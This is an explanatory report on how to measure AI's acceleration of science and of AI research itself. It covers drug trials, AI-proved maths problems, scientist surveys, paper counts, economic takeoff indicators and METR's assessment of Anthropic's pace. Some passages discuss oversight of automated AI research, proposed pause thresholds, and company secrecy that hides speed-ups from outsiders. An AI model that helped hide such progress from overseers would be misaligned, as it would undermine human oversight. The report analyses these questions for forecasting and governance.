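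Rentosertib's Phase III results will be better evidence of AI's effect on science than a decision on zasocitinib can be. If rentosertib works, AI will have found a useful treatment for a disease by identifying a target that researchers had overlooked. That would still be a single success, which Insilico would have to repeat. The company has named 31 candidates and has clearance to test 13 of them in people, so its pipeline may eventually give a better estimate of how often its method works.

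The dates below are the latest public ones as of early December 2026.

| Drug | Target or compound | Phases I and II | Phase III | Outcome or next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Target chosen 2011, compound identified 2020 | Phase I from 2020, Phase IIb results late 2022 | Results December 2025 | FDA decision due mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Work began about 2019, candidate announced February 2021 | First human dose November 2021, Phase IIa from April 2023 to November 2024 | First dose September 2026 | Main results expected October 2029 |
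| GB-0895 | Known target, antibody optimised with AI | Before 2026 | First dose January 2026 | Main results expected late 2028 to early 2029 |
| DSP-1181 | Designed in about 12 months | Phase I from January 2020 | Not reached | Stopped 2021 |
| REC-994 | Existing compound, new use | Phase II results September 2024 | Not reached | Stopped May 2025 |
| SGR-2921 | Designed with physics simulation | Phase I only | Not reached | Stopped August 2025 |

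## Surveys, experiments and output counts in other sciences

Drugs take so long to develop that approvals can't yet reflect the effect of current AI. Projects in other sciences may take months, or even days, so AI could already have had a visible effect there. The effect is clearest in mathematics. Elsewhere, scientists report large time savings and publish more papers, but it is much harder to tell whether they are discovering more.

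### Solved problems in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. Two more were solved that year with AI's help, as the mathematician Christina Pagel recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

The first, in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow under an outside force can break down in a finite time. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once for 88 hours. That totals 880,000 hours, which one person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to complete.

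The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The announcement is four pages long, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Reading the proof at 1,000 lines an hour would take more than eight working years.

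In October OpenAI also released about 700 AI-generated papers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said they had "annihilated" his research field, according to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). The papers included proofs of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much space it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Three months earlier, Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal, largely for proving the standard three-dimensional version with Joshua Zahl, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

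This change is visible without a statistical test. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for more than a century, and several were solved within three months, whereas a 20% rise in drug approvals could take a decade to stand out from ordinary variation. The cause is also easier to identify, since the companies ran the models and announced the results. People still dispute how much credit belongs to humans. Torres reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether researchers' private sessions with OpenAI's tools had shaped the Navier–Stokes proof. If they did, some of the apparent AI output is human work, though the speed of the final step would still be new.

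### How many mathematicians use AI

Famous problems could be a special case, because AI companies choose them and spend heavily on them, so ordinary papers are a better guide to everyday research. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August papers, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

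In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026) manually sorted all 152 papers posted in two fields between 14 and 18 September by what their authors disclosed about AI use.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
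| No statement | 85 | 55.9% |

The share of papers that used AI for the mathematics is between 35%, if none of the 85 papers without a statement did, and 91%, if all of them did. If AI use was as common in those 85 papers as in the rest, the share would be 79%. That is probably too high, since authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

Researchers in other fields also rarely disclose AI use. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports that about 90% of the biomedical papers published in one recent December showed such signs. The two figures cover different papers and years, but the gap is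 so large that disclosure is clearly a poor measure of use.

Rising disclosure in mathematics therefore reflects both more use of AI and more openness about it, in unknown proportions. For every paper in the sample, De Bie emailed the authors to ask for a disclosure statement, and several promised to add one. The publisher Springer plans to require statements with new submissions by the end of 2026. The share of papers that disclose AI use will probably jump when that rule takes effect, even if nobody changes how they work.

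### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), on the blog of one of them, Terence Tao. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but object that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always came with new ideas, which other mathematicians spent years simplifying until students could learn them. A model that produces true statements faster than anyone can absorb them breaks this link between solving problems and understanding.

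Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters. But in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he replies that mathematicians have long relied on work no single person can absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages written over decades. He argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proof in the same way.

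The objection matters more for the claim that science has sped up than for using mathematics to gauge AI's abilities, because a correct proof demonstrates ability whether or not people have understood it. If a thousand new theorems go unread, the count of results rises much more than mathematicians' knowledge does. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that models can now produce a decent result within an hour, and propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability when they hire. If they are right, a count of papers is also a less useful measure of progress than it was.

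Mathematicians have already begun to shift their effort. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a shared online project where some of them are repairing the unclear proofs and missing citations in OpenAI's October papers. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a 40-hour contest to solve open problems with AI. After thousands of people signed a letter against it, the students changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, including one whose existing proof fills more than 250 pages.

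### What scientists report about their own time

In *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. Nearly half use it every day. Saving seven hours would let someone who works 45 hours a week do about 18% more work, since what used to take 45 hours would take 38.

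Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. A backlog can grow even when research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI it comes up with 15 and tests 12. The backlog then grows by three a month even though the laboratory tests 20% more. The survey answers suggest only that testing has sped up less than coming up with hypotheses, which fits the headline of an article by Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet be very good at still hold back discovery.

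Self-reported time savings can be misleading. Scientists have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and people guess badly. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer than without it. Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking AI output (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). And saving seven hours on writing won't speed up a discovery if the experiment is waiting for a machine.

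OpenAI's survey is weaker evidence because it measures expectations and drew on scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure was 97.6% of 250 people, who were asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI.

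Records of what scientists type are more reliable than their memories of it. Liao and colleagues also analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's AI use. The scientists asked for checks, clarification or changes after about a third of their requests. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. But these records can't show what the same scientists would have achieved without AI.

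Randomised experiments could measure whether AI speeds up science. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) is a step towards them. In that study, people and AI models wrote theories about racial and gender inequality, predicted results, and then saw evidence and could revise their theories. Their strengths were complementary. The paper recommends trials that assign each stage of research to people or AI at random, which would also show whether a gain at one stage lasts through to the end of the research.

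### Counting papers

Papers are easy to count, and scientists who use AI publish more of them. Kusumegi et al. (2025) examined preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI use, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and measured how its word choice differed from people's. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first paper this method flagged. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that adopters' output was then higher by 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science).

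These figures are probably too high. The same review describes simulations by Renault and colleagues that found similar increases even though AI had no effect in them, because an author who writes more papers has more chances of being flagged. For example, suppose all authors in a group write two papers a year, and then half of them move up to four for reasons unrelated to AI. If the detector flags one paper in ten at random, it flags at least one paper from 34% of the authors who write four but only 19% of those who write two. The flagged authors, who are counted as AI adopters, then average 3.3 papers and everyone else averages 2.9, so AI appears to raise output by 14% when it has had no effect.

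The survey of scientists also gives reason to doubt the increases of 36% to 60% in paper counts by mid-2024. Saving seven hours a week, with the tools of 2026, would allow about 18% more work. The two results could be consistent if writing takes up so much of the effort behind a paper that help with writing raises the number of papers by more than it raises the amount of research.

In the preprint *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to go with better papers, but that among papers written with AI, it went with worse ones. Editors who once took polished prose as a sign of care can no longer do so. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that universities reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive to researchers whether or not it improves their work.

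The economist James Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that arXiv papers don't have more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that errors in theorems have not become rarer since 2022. The average author's paper count did rise, but mostly because teams grew. If 12 authors write 12 papers with three names on each, they average three papers each. Adding a fourth name to each paper raises the average to four, though the number of papers is the same.

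Brand published in June 2026, just before mathematics changed. A word count two years earlier would have missed the change. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found less AI writing in mathematics than in computer science. Writing style is evidence of who uses AI to write, not of who uses it to prove theorems.

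AI may narrow science even where it increases output. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI helps individual careers but narrows the focus of science as a whole. Co-author James Evans says AI is "completing" fields faster than it opens new ones, according to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. The analysis goes back to the machine learning of the 1980s, so much of it concerns tools unlike today's. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looks at the recent period, using measures such as vocabulary, the range of topics and the links between papers, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

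Comparing AI users with non-users will get harder. If 90% of biomedical papers involve AI, hardly any non-users remain to compare with, so a field's total output would be a better test. If AI raised each user's output by 36%, a field in which 90% of authors used it should publish about a third more papers than it otherwise would.

### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In late 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which appeared to settle much of this. It described a large company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The random order would avoid the selection problem in paper counts, and patents and products are closer to real progress than papers are.

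In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. By then others had relied on it, and *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay, lists it in its references.

Outsiders could not check the figures because they came from one unnamed company. The 44% figure is not usable as evidence for forecasts, and neither is any estimate that rests on it. No study of comparable ambition has replaced this one.

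### Proteins and cells

Laboratory tests are more trustworthy than surveys when they check a prediction against physical results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News report on a Nature article.

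A success rate of 11% is useful when tests are cheap, because a laboratory that tests 26 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. Binding is only the first step towards a medicine, though. The success rate also doesn't measure how much time the models save, which would take a comparison with scientists using only the specialised tools.

AI has been less successful at predicting what happens inside a cell. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when scientists alter particular genes. For pairs of genes, none of the deep-learning models beat simply adding up the effects of altering each gene alone. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, but it shows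 why researchers should compare a model with a simple method before crediting it with speeding up biology.

### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

The results so far fit Duraisamy's view that AI's gains appear first where checking is quick. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar argument for theoretical computer science, where AI systems have found better algorithms and Lean has greatly reduced the cost of verifying them. A little arithmetic shows why it should hold. If an idea costs g to produce and c to check, and a share h of ideas turn out right, then

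cost per correct result = (g + c) / h

Suppose a scientist spends $10,000 on each idea and one idea in five is right, while AI produces an idea for $100. (These are round figures for illustration.)

| Source of ideas | Cost per correct result if a check costs $100 | If a check costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, one in five right | $50,500 | $300,000 |
| AI, one in five right | $1,000 | $250,500 |
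| AI, one in twenty right | $4,000 | $1,002,000 |

AI cuts the cost of a result to a twelfth or less when ideas are cheap to check, even if its ideas are much worse than the scientist's. If checks are expensive, AI saves only about a sixth when its ideas are as good as the scientist's, and more than triples the cost when they are worse. Drug trials are the extreme case of an expensive check.

AI's lead in mathematics has possible explanations other than quick checking. One is that mathematics is desk work, and AI can't yet do much at a laboratory bench. Social science helps to separate the two explanations, because theorising about inequality is also desk work but has no quick test of who is right. Papers there have multiplied, but the experiment on theory building found that people and AI each had strengths, whereas AI has suddenly taken the lead in proving theorems. This favours quick checking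 as the explanation, although one experiment in one field is weak evidence.

AI companies also chose mathematics as a showcase and gave it resources that most sciences don't get, such as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. But they probably chose it partly because it is easy to check, so the two explanations overlap. Easy checking also helps in training. A model can attempt millions of proofs and learn from whether each one is correct, whereas every new fact about a cell requires an experiment. The cell-prediction models may have failed for lack of training data, since the comparison itself was quick to run.

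Paper counts rose even in fields where checking is slow, but they include preprints that nobody has checked yet. The blog Proofs and Prompts, introducing Kretschmer (2026), *On AI Disclosures*, notes that AI has made papers easy to produce while they remain hard to referee. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that AI-written papers are inundating mathematics journals. So the delay has moved to refereeing, much as it has moved to laboratory work in experimental fields.

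Choosing what to test then matters more. When Google's Co-Scientist system proposed and ranked biomedical hypotheses, human experts still chose which ones to test in the lab, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

If easy checking explains where clear gains have appeared so far, the next ones should come in fields with quick, decisive tests, such as algorithm design and protein binding. A slower science should see clear gains only when its tests become easier to run, for example through robotic laboratories. A sudden run of confirmed discoveries in a field where each test takes years would be evidence against this explanation.

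## Direct measures of AI research and the economy as warning signs

If AI helps first in fields where results are quick to check, AI research itself should speed up long before medicine does, since a researcher can often test an idea on a small model within days. Measurements of AI research could therefore be a much earlier warning sign of transformative AI than drug approvals. Economic statistics might also be an earlier sign, since governments publish output figures within months.

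### Twelve economic indicators

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", after which information technology and AI would make growth keep accelerating. He concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Takeoff Tracker* updates his test monthly.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six indicators, including the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because a takeoff could raise or lower it. Companies might build many machines before output grew much, which would raise the ratio. Later, machines that needed no workers would each produce more, which would lower it. The lab then added measures of growth, interest rates, energy use and supply chains, for a total of twelve indicators.

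To score an indicator, the lab's researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how far it normally deviates from that line. They then simulate many versions of the years since 2019 in which the indicator stays around its 2010 level. If the real figure for the past year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated figures, it counts as strong evidence of takeoff. A figure from the 80th to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as evidence against takeoff. Figures between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral. The table gives the scores as of June 2026.

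| Score | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in overall productivity and in energy use; real interest rates; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
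| Evidence against | None |

The last two neutral indicators measure the share of a buyer's spending that pays for capital instead of labour across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any human work. Neither indicator has risen, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

Both strong scores depend heavily on the scoring method. The simulations hold each indicator at its 2010 level, so one that keeps rising as it did before 2019 will eventually count as evidence of takeoff. Suppose a share rises by 0.2 percentage points a year and normally strays about one point from its trend. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level and would score as strong evidence, although its trend had not changed. The lab chose this method deliberately, so that the persistence of an old trend would count. But it describes both strong indicators as continuing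 their historical upward trends, so AI may have had little to do with either.

Some indicators would also score highly by luck. If nothing had changed and the twelve were independent, 2.4 of them on average would reach the 80th percentile, and five or more would do so about 7% of the time. Five did reach it, but three of those concern software or computing equipment, which tend to rise together, so the chance of getting five or more by luck is higher than 7%.

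Most of the twelve measures would change only once AI was already transforming the economy. The lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to leading ones, which it considers more speculative. Interest rates are the main exception. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest, and rates could rise before growth does. Real interest rates were high in mid-2026 but within their historical range. But rates would react only to a speed-up that investors knew about, and AI companies can keep one private. If Kokotajlo is right that the danger may come before the growth, growth figures could look normal until it was too late to avert it.

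### What to measure in AI research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures participants suggested into three groups.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Timing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Finishing tasks that take people months; handling vague instructions; learning on the job | Can lead | Hard to define, and not specific to AI research |
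| Tests on AI research tasks | Fixing code; running experiments; proposing ideas | Can lead | Tidier than real work |
| Signs inside companies | Spending on computing; hiring; the gap between internal and public models | Trail | Hard to collect, and often secret |

AI abilities can give early warning because a model must be able to do a task before anyone relies on it. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks by difficulty, from software engineering, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a laboratory's strategy. Companies can't fully automate research until AI can do all of these, but participants in their workshop knew of no benchmarks for proposing ideas or setting strategy. Evidence about the hardest tasks may therefore arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each level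 to the next.

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson proposed that AI companies track three things. The first is software progress, which means every improvement that doesn't come from more computing power, such as better training algorithms, data or prompts. The second is how well AI does difficult research tasks like those the companies' own staff do. The third is how much AI raises the staff's productivity, estimated with surveys and randomised trials.

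Davidson wanted companies to pause if either of two warning signs appeared before they had protections in place, such as outside oversight and security that could keep a foreign government from stealing the model. The first is that AI has doubled the pace of software progress, so that three years of progress at the 2020–23 rate takes less than 18 months. The second is that AI can complete a wide range of difficult research tasks by itself. He expected a gradual speed-up, which the first sign would show in time, and added the second in case one new model caused a sudden jump.

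Davidson cited an estimate that training algorithms had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so training an equally good model took 60% less computing power each year. At that rate, algorithms become about 16 times as efficient in three years, so a 16-fold gain in under 18 months would meet his threshold for this part of software progress.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A company that credited the algorithm with the whole fourfold gain would overstate how much progress it could make without more computing power. Davidson thinks the error is small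 if companies measure every few months, as he guesses they do, because their computing power doesn't grow much in between. He asks them to publish the data.

Better data may still not settle how far the speed-up will go. Some people at the workshop expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than humans, others expected a plateau, and each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. For example, a sceptic might take AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist might blame software tools that somebody will soon fix.

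Toner and colleagues describe four ways the speed-up could develop. Progress could compound until people hardly take part. Research could become highly automated, but progress could level off because each discovery gets harder. Progress could be limited by a few tasks that AI can't do, as in Amdahl's law. Or research could keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. AI's share of the research grows in all four, so it is a poor guide to which one is happening. The overall pace of progress is more useful.

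### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR, the research group that ran the 2025 trial of experienced programmers, has measured that pace at one company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

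Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the estimates behind this conclusion.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |
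| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff polls about their own work | About 12 times |

Anthropic's score on the index, which combines many tests, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Brinsa adds that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. If Anthropic's score had been rising by 8 points a year and the industry's by 10, a new rate of 15 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only 1.5 times the industry's.

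The polls measure something else. Employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Even if they were right, researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as time to think of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

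software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour includes work by people and by AI, and research compute is the computing power used to run experiments. If labour increased twelvefold and compute stayed the same, progress would be 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed the same, or twice as much of both.

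People disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's rough estimate is 80%, although it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Tadepalli objects that companies also use computing power for experiments, and have a strong reason to buy more of it when their researchers become more productive. He calculates that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. If he is right, the supply of chips limits how long the speed-up can continue, whereas a speed-up caused mostly by AI without extra chips could compound.

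Whether AI's acceleration of AI research compounds depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Davidson's 2023 example, one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and their findings make it possible to run two copies of it on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. Davidson reported that image-recognition algorithms met this condition by a small margin between 2012 and 2016, but the data were noisy and may not apply to today's models.

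Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company will consider it met when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of the research is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company already has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

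The benchmark data alone can't support that extrapolation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but also that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Choosing which experiment to run next has no clear answer. AI could double the rate at which benchmark scores rise and still leave those choices to people, and the speed-up would then level off.

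### What the companies report about themselves

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

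Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he didn't claim the process runs without people, and that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

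Both statements can be true, because AI can do a large part of the work on each new model without raising the pace if the remaining problems get harder at the same time. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, because a company can release several versions of one family together or spread them over a year. The October report deserves more weight because it uses an index that the company tracks over time, although outsiders can't check it.

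Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up suggests that most of the extra code doesn't lead to better models, or that code was never the main obstacle.

Companies can also compare successive models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's losses in November 2026 and proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches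 models to solve science problems and write code. If AI sped up research on that stage alone, the loss would not change.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders who rely on those estimates will underrate software progress. If they think a model took 4 × 10^26 operations when it took 10^26, they will attribute to computing power a fourfold gain that came from better methods.

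### Secrecy and self-interest

Companies usually keep this kind of information secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosures. Davidson (2023) made the related point that rival companies can estimate how much computing power each of them will have, but software progress is very hard to see from outside.

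METR's assessment shows how much evidence remains hidden even when a company cooperates. Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement much more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

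The wording of public statements matters too. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

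Self-interest can bias these reports in either direction. Reporting fast progress impresses investors and recruits, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to attract investment. But several companies' safety policies require stricter precautions once AI can automate research, which gives those companies a reason to report that it can't yet. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by always lowering a company's figure.

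Laws do little to help so far. According to Toner and colleagues, neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's transparency law covers most of the measures they list. Some companies volunteer information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations. These arrangements depend on the company's consent, whereas a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States without FDA approval, which anybody can look up.

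### How much each observation should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these signals. Start with odds on fast takeoff against slow takeoff, and multiply them by how much more likely an observation is under one than under the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if takeoff is fast / chance if it is slow)

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose someone begins in 2026 with even odds, and the question is what they will believe at the end of 2030.

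Drug approvals will probably stay flat until 2030 whether takeoff is fast or slow, because most drugs approved by then will have been in human trials by 2026. Suppose the chance of flat approvals is 95% if takeoff is fast and 90% if it is slow, since a slow takeoff leaves a little more time for AI to shorten trials. Flat approvals would then raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 51%. A clear rise would lower it to 33%, but the chance of seeing one is only 7.5%.

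The other observation is a jump in AI research, meaning that it runs at three times its 2024–25 pace for a year while the rest of the economy looks much as it does now. Under a slow takeoff, AI good enough to do that should already be raising output elsewhere, so suppose the chance of such a jump is 20%, compared with 80% under a fast takeoff. Companies are secretive, so suppose also that only half of such jumps become public. That makes the chance of a public report 10% under a slow takeoff and 40% under a fast one.

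| Observation by the end of 2030 | Chance if slow | Chance if fast | Probability of fast takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals flat | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Approvals clearly higher | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Public report of a jump in AI research | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| No public report of a jump | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| No jump, if every jump became public | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Public report of a jump, if false reports also occur | 18% | 42% | 70% |

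Secrecy makes an absence of reports less reassuring. With full disclosure, hearing of no jumps would cut the probability of a fast takeoff to 20%, but with half the jumps hidden, it would fall only to 40%. A true report remains equally strong evidence, because hiding half the jumps halves the chance of a report under both kinds of takeoff.

Exaggeration makes a reported jump weaker evidence. The last row assumes a 10% chance that somebody reports a jump when none has happened, which lowers the probability after a report from 80% to 70%. Outside evaluators such as METR can help with both problems by finding jumps that companies haven't announced and rejecting ones they have exaggerated.

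The twofold speed-up that METR measured is a much weaker signal than a threefold one would be. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post written around the start of 2025, contrasts a slow and a fast scenario for reaching AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Even its slow scenario includes a twofold speed-up of AI companies' researchers. If the chance of such a speed-up were 50% in the slow scenario and 70% in the fast one, observing it would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 50% to 58%.

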